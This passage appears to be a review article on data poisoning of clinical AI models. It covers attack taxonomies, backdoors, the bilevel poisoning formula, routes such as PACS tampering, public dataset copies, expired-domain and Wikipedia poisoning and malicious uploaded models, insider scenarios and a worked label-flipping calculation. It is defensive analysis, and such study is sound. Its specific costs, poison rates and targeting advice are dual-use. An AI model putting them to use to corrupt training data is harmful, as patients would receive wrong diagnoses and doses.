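# Data Poisoning and the Integrity of Clinical AI Models

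## What data poisoning is and how a clinical model learns from its data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. An attacker adds, changes or removes training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Health systems are exposed because they now use such models in diagnosis, documentation, triage, treatment planning and resource allocation (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*).

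Data poisoning began outside medicine. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Most of the terms below come from that document, a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. Most later research, at least up to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), concerned ordinary image classifiers, so claims about clinical models often rely on work with non-medical images.

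### How training works

A clinical model might estimate the chance that a patient will die within 30 days of admission. Each training example describes one past patient with a set of inputs (age, blood pressure, laboratory values) and a label (died or survived). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple risk score has one parameter per input plus a constant, while an image network can have many millions. Before training, the parameters have arbitrary values, so the predictions are useless.

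A loss function turns each error into a number. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave a 90% chance of death to a patient who did die, the loss is about 0.11. If it gave 10%, the loss is 2.3. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss over all the examples as small as possible, and it proceeds in small steps:

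$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the average loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The minus sign makes each parameter move in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this update thousands of times, usually with a small batch of examples each time.

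The training procedure does not check whether labels are true. In logistic regression, the standard method behind simple risk scores, each record shifts the model's parameters in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the label. Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 probability of death for a patient who died, whose label is 1. The gap is 0.1. If the label is changed to "survived", which is 0, the gap becomes 0.9, and the same record shifts the parameters nine times as much in the opposite direction. Large neural networks fit false labels even more easily. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which networks trained on completely random labels reached zero error on their training data and then failed on new data.

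Because a model can memorise in this way, developers keep some cases out of training and test the model on those. A good score on held-out cases is evidence that the model has learned patterns that apply beyond its training data, but it is weaker evidence that the data was not poisoned. If a hospital randomly splits one contaminated dataset, poisoned examples end up in both the training and test sets, and the model's score rises when it reproduces the attacker's errors.

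### Three kinds of clinical model

Risk and dosing models use tabular data, typically from electronic health records (EHRs). A risk model returns a probability, while a dosing model returns a quantity, and its loss is often the squared difference between the predicted dose and the dose the patient turned out to need. Some of these models are decision trees, which developers also fit to labeled examples, but by splitting patients into groups rather than taking gradient steps.

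Image classifiers take the pixels of an X-ray, a scan or a microscope slide and return a finding. Most are convolutional neural networks, which detect small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones. Training one from scratch takes many images, so developers often download a network someone else has trained. Cinà and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the downloaded part turns each image into a list of features and stays fixed, while the developer trains only a final classifier on top. The downloaded network can therefore be corrupted, as can the hospital's own images.

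Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model reads a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The next token in the text serves as the label, so anyone who writes a page that ends up in the collection supplies both the input and the answer treated as correct. There is too much text to check by hand. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then uses much smaller datasets, such as medical questions with sample answers, and developers often add a further stage in which people rank competing replies. Zhao and colleagues treat each stage as a separate opportunity for an attacker.

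### What the attacker wants, can change and knows

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by goal. Indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, lowers a model's accuracy overall until it is unusable. They add that the damage is usually large enough to show up in standard performance figures. Cinà and colleagues similarly note that if a contractor hired to train a model returned one that performed badly overall, it would fail the client's acceptance test.

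Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because the attacker changes the model's behaviour only on chosen cases. The narrowest version targets a single test image. The version that matters most for medicine targets a whole subpopulation, which the attacker defines by shared features, such as an age band combined with a diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues report that this takes little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the group, so attacking a small group takes few examples. However, Cinà and colleagues note that the method's success varies from one subpopulation to another.

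In a backdoor attack, the model learns to respond to a trigger (a particular mark, phrase or data pattern) and behaves normally when the trigger is absent. This is the only class in the taxonomy that requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, since someone has to add the trigger to those inputs.

The second question is what the attacker can alter:

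- **Labels only.** Label flipping leaves every scan and laboratory value as it was and changes the recorded diagnosis.
- **Inputs only.** In clean-label poisoning the attacker changes the image or record slightly and the label stays correct to a human eye. This fits settings where somebody else assigns the labels, such as a pathologist.
- **Whole records.** The attacker inserts invented patients or documents, or deletes real ones. (The NIST definition of data poisoning names inserting and modifying; deletion is a natural extension.)
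- **The model itself.** Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. It covers direct changes to the parameters, and also corrupted updates in federated learning, where hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' data.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. This is rarely realistic, and researchers study it mainly to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing and can at most send queries to the model and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and may know the design but not the parameters, or may hold data that resembles the training set. The insiders Abtahi and colleagues describe, such as radiology technicians, documentation staff and research coordinators, are gray-box attackers. They can add records in their ordinary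 work and know roughly what kind of model the hospital uses, but they cannot change the code. An attacker in that position can train a substitute model, use it to design the poisoned data and hope that the data has the same effect on the real model. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks work this way.

### The two-level formula

All of this fits into one piece of mathematics. With one symbol dropped for simplicity, Cinà and colleagues write indiscriminate poisoning as

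$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \theta)$$

On the right-hand side, $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data and $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the data that the attacker controls. $\delta$ is the set of changes made to $\mathcal{D}_p$, and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the result. The sign $\cup$ combines $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ into the dataset that the hospital actually uses, and $\arg\min$ gives the parameters $\theta$ that make the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ smallest. The right-hand side is therefore an ordinary training procedure, and $\theta^\star$ is the model it produces.

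The left-hand side describes the attacker's problem. $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of clean cases that stands in for future patients, and $L$ measures the trained model's loss on them. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, which might be limited to labels or to alterations too faint for a radiologist to notice. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ in $\Delta$ that maximizes this loss. The attacker influences $\theta^\star$ only indirectly, because the defender sets it by training the model properly on the poisoned data.

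A targeted attack changes the left-hand side to

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^\star) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \theta^\star)$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the target cases with the labels that the attacker wants them to receive. The second term makes the attack work. The first keeps the model accurate for everybody else, so concealment is built into the objective. For a backdoor the formula is the same, except that the cases in $\mathcal{V}_t$ carry the trigger.

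The attacker's problem is hard to solve exactly because every trial change to the data alters the model, so in principle each trial requires retraining. Even choosing the best labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that early attacks avoided this difficulty by using simple models whose training problem can be solved exactly; for neural networks, the attacker has to approximate. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) also cites the amount of computation as the reason attackers use rules of thumb. The damage that a rule of thumb achieves is a lower bound on what a better-chosen set of changes could do, so a failed attack is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

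### What is not data poisoning

Pi, Wang and Pi (2025), in *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model*, put the poisoning formula next to the one for an altered input at the time of use, which the NIST taxonomy calls evasion:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} \; L(x', y; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The attacker starts from a real input $x$, such as one patient's scan, with correct label $y$, and looks for a version $x'$ that raises the loss while staying within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original. (The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the distance.) The problem has no second level because the parameters $\theta$ are fixed, so putting the original scan back restores the original answer. Poisoning leaves the parameters wrong for every later patient of the affected kind, even though their scans are genuine. The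 distinction is less clear for models that keep adjusting to incoming cases, because an input at the time of use is also training data.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which someone hides an instruction in text the model will read, such as an imported clinical note, and the model treats it as a command. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) place prompt injection among the threats that arise after a model enters clinical use, and poisoning among those that arise before. They also warn that staff may mistake a poisoned model's behaviour for an attack during use, and so look for the cause in the wrong place.

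In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a given patient was in the training data, or to reconstruct parts of a record, without changing the model's answers to everyone else. However, some of the work that Vassilev and colleagues review uses poisoning to make such leaks easier.

Unintentional errors are the hardest to tell apart from poisoning. The NIST taxonomy leaves out accidental flaws, which is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks but doesn't much help a hospital with a malfunctioning model. A wrong diagnosis has the same effect on a gradient step whether a clerk miscoded it or an attacker changed it. Random mistakes tend to scatter and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker concentrates changes where they have the most effect. But unintentional bias is concentrated too, for instance when a dataset contains few patients from one group or doctors have long underdiagnosed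 them. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an insider plants about 250 poisoned images in a training set of one million (0.025%), and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The errors look like known disparities in care, and years pass before anyone finds the cause. The model's errors alone may not be enough to tell whether someone caused them deliberately.

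### How overall accuracy can hide a failure

A diagnostic model's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Its accuracy is the share of all patients, with or without the disease, whom it classifies correctly.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests a cancer detector on 10,000 scans, 500 of which show cancer. A small group of patients accounts for 400 of the scans and 20 of the cancers. The poisoned model misses most cancers in that group but behaves exactly like a clean model on all other scans.

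| Model and patients | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy cleared | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all | 450 | 50 | 9,025 | 475 | 94.75% |
| Poisoned, all | 434 | 66 | 9,025 | 475 | 94.59% |
| Clean, small group | 18 | 2 | 361 | 19 | 94.75% |
| Poisoned, small group | 2 | 18 | 361 | 19 | 90.75% |

Specificity is 95% in every row. Sensitivity in the small group falls from 90% to 10%, yet overall accuracy drops by only 0.16 percentage points, less than the roughly 0.2 points by which it would typically vary by chance between samples of 10,000 scans. Overall sensitivity is a slightly better hint, falling from 90% to 86.8%. Even within the small group, accuracy stays above 90%, because most members are healthy and the model still classifies them correctly. The failure is clear only when sensitivity is calculated for that group alone, which requires a tester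 to think of checking the group.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Here the attacked inputs are the 20 cancers in the small group, and the intended result is a miss. The poisoned model missed 18 of them, so its attack success rate is 90%. The clean model missed two of the same 20, which gives a baseline of 10%, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without that baseline.

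## How corrupted data and models can reach a clinical system

A poisoning attack works only if the attacker can get altered data, or an altered model, into the training process. Many people handle clinical data between a patient's visit and a finished model, and at most steps someone can change it in the course of ordinary work. Researchers have measured a few of the possible routes, careless data handling has exposed others with no attacker involved, and for the rest there are only plausible scenarios.

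### Patient records and AI-written notes

Staff type, measure or dictate most clinical data. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that health care training data comes from hundreds of collection points, including hospitals, outpatient clinics, imaging centres, pathology laboratories and home monitoring devices. Staff add records at these points as part of their job, so an insider doesn't have to break into anything. In one of their examples, 50 institutions pool about 20,000 records each, and an insider at one of them plants 250 poisoned records. They say these records, 0.025% of the pool, would be invisible to statistical anomaly detection, but they did not test this. The same 250 records are more than 1% of what that institution contributed, so checking each contributor separately is more likely to detect them than checking the whole pool.

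AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, extend this access to people who don't work for the hospital. If the hospital later trains a model on its notes, what patients said becomes training data. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario based on this, which they call a medical scribe Sybil attack (in computer security, a Sybil attack is one party posing as many). An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people, who book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted histories. The scribe transcribes them accurately, and when the hospital next trains a model on its notes, the model learns a false link between certain symptoms and a harmless diagnosis. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the recruits would cost $100 to $400 each, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total.

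That price looks low for people who have to attend appointments and keep quiet for over a year. The scenario also requires doctors to act as scripted, but a patient who describes chest pain is likely to get an electrocardiogram and a blood test, and those results enter the record too. Abtahi and colleagues give the scenario their lowest confidence rating and note that it has no precedent.

AI-written notes can also degrade training data without any attacker. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, survey what happens when generative models train on the output of earlier models. They write the training data in round $t$ as

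$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the data that humans produced, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the output of the current model and $\lambda_t$ is the share of model output in the mix. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so each round starts with fewer rare patterns than the last. In a hospital the rare patterns would include unusual presentations of disease, though the studies that Xie and Hu review concern general text and images and not patient notes.

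Xie and Hu separate this from poisoning because nobody intends it. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that the two could combine, since a scribe that retrains on its own notes would keep repeating a planted pattern. The work on model collapse gives some reason to doubt this, because a planted pattern is rare and might fade along with other rare patterns. Neither paper reports an experiment that would settle the question.

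### Image archives

Hospitals keep their scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central server that receives images from the scanners and passes them to radiologists. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that an outsider could alter the images on the way. They intercepted and manipulated CT scans inside a working hospital's network during a covert penetration test, a staged break-in that probes security. They also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet, and remarked that health care security policy mostly covers data privacy, with less attention to integrity.

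To test whether radiologists would notice altered scans, researchers gave three of them a mix of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a fake tumour added, and judged 94% of the patients whose real tumours had been erased to be healthy. After learning about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with erased ones. A lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every altered case.

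Mirsky and colleagues altered these scans as inputs and did not train a model on them. But scans stay in the archive, and archives become training sets. A radiologist who is fooled also writes a report describing the tumour that isn't there, so a later training set would contain a false image with a matching label, and comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. However, each such example involves a real patient with a wrong diagnosis, and some of those patients will have a biopsy that contradicts the scan.

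### Labels

Clinical experts, PhD students or paid annotators at technology companies may label medical images, according to *Copycats*, a study of how medical image datasets spread (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024). Because expert time is costly, dataset creators have often used software instead to extract diagnoses from written reports, which Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues say makes the labels less reliable. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes one such dataset, with labels taken from free-text reports for more than 220,000 chest X-ray studies from one hospital. Changing a few rules in the extraction software could relabel thousands of images at once without altering the images themselves.

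Few people can check a medical label. It takes a radiologist to spot a wrong label on a chest X-ray, whereas almost anyone can see that a photograph of a dog is mislabeled "cat", and radiologists disagree on some cases. Sometimes nobody can check the answer yet. Organ allocation is the extreme case, because a model that predicts survival after a transplant can only be checked against what happens to patients over the following years. The United States performs about 40,000 transplants a year, and Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a deliberate bias in the allocation model would take three to five years to show up in the outcomes.

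Their estimate may even be optimistic. They note that for decades doctors used a kidney function formula that adjusted for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until the adjustment was removed in 2022. That adjustment was visible in the formula, and a similar bias spread across a neural network's parameters would be harder to see.

### Research extracts and public copies

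Before data reaches a model, somebody removes names, discards blurred scans and chooses which cases to keep. Data analysts and research coordinators usually do this with short programs, and anyone who can edit the program can drop patients or alter values. The same step often removes information needed for later checks. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe shared datasets reduced to images and disease labels, with no age, sex, hospital or scanner. Without age and sex, nobody can calculate sensitivity for a demographic group, which would expose a targeted attack. If patient identifiers are missing, images of one person can end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the score.

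Medical datasets also tend to be small, and researchers reuse them heavily. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* cites a review of 511 papers from machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2019, which found that only 23% of those on health care used data from more than one institution. With so few alternatives, a popular public dataset can be used to train many models.

People also upload their own copies of public datasets to other sites. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tracked copies of the skin lesion images in the ISIC archive, which researchers use to train melanoma detectors. In May 2024 they found 640 related datasets on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data, and 27 on Hugging Face, a similar site that also hosts models. The Kaggle versions took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much as the 38 gigabytes of originals. Some were cropped or had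 extra annotations, and several versions with around 13,000 downloads gave no original source or licence. Another Kaggle dataset, with "lung" in its title, contained images of hearts, and one copy of a skin lesion dataset contained images from a different one.

The sites do little to stop this. Kaggle calculates a usability score for each dataset and uses it to rank search results, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a perfect score, and the provenance listed for some was as vague as "uses internet sources". People don't always follow the original owner's rules. Users of MIMIC-CXR, the source of the X-ray dataset above, must sign an agreement not to share it, yet Hugging Face hosted a copy with no documentation. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the original, has editors who vet each submission and can send it back if the documentation is incomplete.

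More recent work suggests that the copying reaches well beyond skin images. *Dataset Collections* (2026) compared public 3D medical image datasets using perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay much the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. It found widespread reuse across datasets that look independent, and it published about 526,000 of the hashes so that others can compare their own images. Such reuse matters more as developers merge public data into larger training sets. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) surveys more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets as a source of training data for foundation models, large general-purpose models that others then adapt. If an altered image is in three of the merged datasets, the model is trained on it three times, and a developer who holds back one dataset for testing may be testing on images that were also in the training data.

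None of these studies looked for poisoned copies, and none found one. They do show that a poisoned copy would be one among many copies, and that most users would have no original to compare it with. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also point out that commercial clinical products are unlikely to rely on open data alone, because companies buy or negotiate access to better-documented images. The copies are therefore a more direct risk to academic models and to hospitals that build their own.

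### Prediction models built on data of unknown origin

Prediction models built on data of unknown origin may have reached clinical practice. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Neither has a record of when, where, why or how the data were collected. The researchers checked both against nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson is a doctoral student. Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had built prediction models on these datasets. Three of the models had evidence of use in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited another, and 86 review articles cited the studies.

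The data did not look real. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the files contained thousands of duplicated patients and hardly any missing values, which is very unusual for hospital records. Researchers who used the stroke data attributed it variously to clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization, and health records held by the consultancy McKinsey. When Gibson and a co-author questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. The journal later retracted the paper. One of the 125 studies said its model would be used at a hospital in Indonesia, and another said its model was being deployed in a heart clinic.

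By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reported that developers had built 11 more models into phone or computer tools, and that two, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to describe their data and that the datasets broke no rules. It said the datasets were meant for benchmarking and development, not as evidence for decisions about patients.

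There is no sign that anyone made these datasets to harm patients, so this is not a case of poisoning, but it is the best evidence that poisoned data could reach clinics this way. An anonymous upload with no stated origin got past authors, reviewers and editors and reached a few clinics, despite defects that a basic check would have caught. A careful attacker would leave fewer defects, but could not control which of Kaggle's more than 550,000 datasets researchers use, so this would be a very unreliable way to target a particular hospital.

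### Web-scale collections

Hospitals rarely collect data from the open web, but they use models pretrained on it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could get chosen content into a dataset collected from the web.

One attack exploits how many large image datasets are distributed, as lists of web addresses and captions from which each user downloads the pictures. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it later see different things. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images listed in LAION-400M (roughly 400 million) or COYO-700M (roughly 750 million). COYO-700M was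 vulnerable on the day of its release, because it had taken nearly a year to compile and some domains had already lapsed.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. On their own computers, they also replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials. Attacks designed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

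Carlini and colleagues' other attack uses Wikipedia, which forbids automated copying of the live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot schedule was predictable, so a false edit made shortly before a snapshot could remain in it after being removed from the site. The researchers estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get altered text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. These figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. The estimates are untested, since the researchers made no edits themselves. Still, an attacker targeting one drug or disease would need to alter only a handful of articles, and could also publish false medical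 pages elsewhere on the web.

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six image datasets added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change completely if even one pixel does. A downloader can then reject any image that differs from the original. This protection is reliable, but it discards many images. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Perceptual hashes would keep those images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original. The fingerprints in *Dataset Collections* are therefore much more useful for tracing copies than for detecting tampering. Three large datasets published after the first version of the study still came without cryptographic hashes.

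Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed hands and was serving different images, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found no malicious case among the few thousand domains they sampled. All of these datasets are collections of general images and text, and the study did not address how much of a planted error would survive in a medical model built on them.

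### Pretrained models and their suppliers

Developers can skip most of these steps by downloading a finished model from a public site, which lets attackers skip them too by uploading a malicious one. In March 2024 Ars Technica reported that the security firm JFrog had found about 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded (reposted by l33tdawg, 2024). JFrog judged 10 of them malicious, and the rest seemed to be harmless demonstrations. heise online's *Hugging Face* later described two more models whose malicious code the site's scanners had missed. In May 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported that attacks through Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site that distributes add-on skills for AI systems, had continued despite new security measures.

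In the JFrog and heise cases, the danger came from ordinary computer code in the model file that runs when somebody opens it. Loading such a file is a serious problem for a hospital, and an intruder on the training computer could go on to alter data. The reports don't describe anyone changing a model's medical answers. That would be harder to find, because the file would contain only numbers, and a scanner that looks for harmful code wouldn't detect a changed parameter.

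Commercial suppliers close off some of these routes but add another risk. A vendor with licensed, documented images has less need of anonymous copies from Kaggle. However, many hospitals may depend on the same vendor, and Abtahi and colleagues suggest that one poisoned foundation model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. Each hospital would see only its own share of the errors. The paper's precedent is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders compromised a company's software build process and so reached thousands of its customers. It shows that attackers target suppliers, though the attack involved network software rather than training data.

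Hospitals that build their own models are still exposed to corrupted data and models. Abtahi and colleagues note that hospital teams usually start from someone else's pretrained model and use open-source software, often with fewer security specialists than a large vendor has. Hospital insiders can reach the training data whether the hospital or a vendor builds the model.

### The eight scenarios of Abtahi and colleagues

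The scribe attack and the poisoned vendor model are two of eight scenarios analyzed by Abtahi and colleagues. Their analysis is the most detailed attempt so far to apply poisoning research to hospitals. They selected 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 and combined the results with their knowledge of clinical workflows. In most of the scenarios, the attacker is an insider.

| Target | Route | Imagined harm | Estimated time to discovery | Confidence |
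|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider adds images to the archive used for retraining | Missed disease in chosen patient groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for treatment decisions | Insider submits biased feedback during fine-tuning | Skewed drug recommendations | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling agent | Insider submits fake feedback | Schedules that favour some providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
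| Pathology classifier trained by federated learning | One institution sends corrupted updates | Rare cancers misclassified at every site | Over a year | Medium |
| AI scribe and every model trained on its notes | Recruited patients recite scripts | Biased diagnosis | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider alters past allocation records | Some centres or groups favoured | 3–5 years | Low |
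| Triage in a crisis | Insider alters records of past crises | Lower priority for chosen groups | Over a year | Low |
| Vendor's foundation model | Attacker poisons the vendor's pretraining | Hidden fault in many hospitals at once | Over a year | Medium |

No scenario received a high rating, which would have meant direct support from experiments relevant to health care. A medium rating means that similar studies in related fields support the scenario, and a low rating means that the scenario is an extrapolation with considerable uncertainty. Abtahi and colleagues state that the scenarios are "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and that the times to discovery come from expert judgment.

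Parts of the paper sound more certain than these ratings. Abtahi and colleagues write in the introduction that studies have shown health care AI systems to be vulnerable to a few hundred poisoned examples, but their summary of the experiments lists mostly standard language and image benchmarks, with "some medical imaging datasets" in one row. They also gave priority to papers that reported reproducible attacks, so failed attempts were less likely to be counted. The scenarios are a good list of places to check, but they don't give a hospital any basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

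### Who would want to do this

Money is the most obvious motive. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) notes that fraud is already pervasive in American health care. One form is upcoding, in which a provider looks for combinations of billing codes that bring a higher payment. The preprint suggests treating upcoding as an existing attack on the algorithms that set reimbursement. It also predicts that drug approvals worth billions of dollars will depend on a model's reading of trial images. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science* with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. In one of their hypothetical examples, a doctor chooses particular synonyms in a patient's notes to get past an algorithm that scores opioid risk.

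Both papers concern altered inputs to a finished model. For somebody who wants one claim paid or one patient misdiagnosed, changing that patient's record is faster and more certain than corrupting a training set and waiting for the hospital to retrain. The same applies to most of the motives Mirsky and colleagues list for altering scans, such as insurance fraud, murder or removing a political candidate. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who gains a little from each of many decisions. Abtahi and colleagues name insurers that want triage to produce fewer claims, drug companies that want their products recommended more often, competitors and ideological groups. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also mentions drug companies and health care providers. These are guesses about who would benefit, and neither paper accuses an actual company.

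Upcoding, or recording patients as sicker than they are, can damage a clinical model. Diagnosis codes in health records often serve as training labels, and a model trained on upcoded records will learn the exaggeration. These labels are deliberately falsified, although the usual definition of poisoning excludes them because the purpose was to get a higher payment rather than to change a model.

Protest is a more recent motive. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described an online movement whose members publish misleading or corrupted material, hoping that future AI models will learn from it and become less useful. This is indiscriminate poisoning in the NIST taxonomy. The activists target large technology companies, but a medical model built on a general one would inherit any corruption the general model had learned, and the article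 warns of collateral damage.

### The record of real incidents

Abtahi and colleagues report no confirmed poisoning of a clinical model in use, and their conclusion treats documented clinical disasters as still to come. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said that the paper's cases are hypothetical and that it does not suggest such attacks are happening now. The closest documented events each lack part of such an attack. The Kaggle datasets reached clinics, but apparently no attacker was involved. Attackers were behind the uploads to Hugging Face, but they used harmful code rather than poisoning. Mirsky and colleagues altered scans inside a real hospital, but they did so as researchers and did not tamper with its models.

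The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that hospitals are safe. To confirm one, an investigator would need to notice a pattern of errors that looks like ordinary bias, obtain the training data, find the altered records and show that somebody had changed them on purpose. For many of the models described here, the investigator would be unable to obtain the training data. Nobody has been able to establish where the Kaggle stroke data came from, even though the complete file is public and more than a hundred papers have used it.

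## Changed labels and values in diagnostic and dosing models

An investigator with a clinical model's training data could estimate, without retraining the model, how much each record influenced it. An attacker can use the same calculation to decide which records to alter. The simplest alteration is label flipping, which changes only the recorded outcome or diagnosis.

### How far one record moves a fitted model

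The calculation comes from an old statistical tool, the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. Adding one record $z$ to a dataset of $n$ records shifts the model's parameters by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters and $\ell(z, \hat\theta)$ for the loss on that record. As in training, the gradient and the minus sign give a change in the parameters that lowers the record's own loss. The factor $1/n$ appears because each record has weight $1/n$ in the average loss.

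$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values. When many records affect a parameter, the loss curves sharply and multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, makes the shift small. The same change to a record moves a parameter much further when few records affect it, which is why small patient groups are easy targets.

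Changing a record is the same as removing the old version $z$ and adding a new one, $z'$:

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1} \left( \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z', \hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \hat\theta) \right)$$

In logistic regression, the gradient for one patient is $(p - y)\,x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ the label and $x$ the list of inputs. Changing the label from 1 to 0 changes this gradient by exactly $x$, whatever the model predicted. The effect therefore depends on how unusual the patient's inputs are, and an attacker gains nothing by choosing patients whom the model predicts well or badly.

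The formula assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and a small change to the data. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits, removing training images one at a time and retraining. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. Neural networks violate the assumptions, but they still found the approximation informative for these models. The formula doesn't apply directly to decision trees, which have no gradient.

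### Forty labels in 20,000

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict a complication from the records of 20,000 patients, 2,000 of whom had it. In one subgroup of 400 patients, 80 had the complication, a risk of 20%. An insider changes 40 of those 80 records to "no complication", which alters 0.2% of all records. The overall recorded rate falls from 10% to 9.8%, but the subgroup's recorded risk falls from 20% to 10%.

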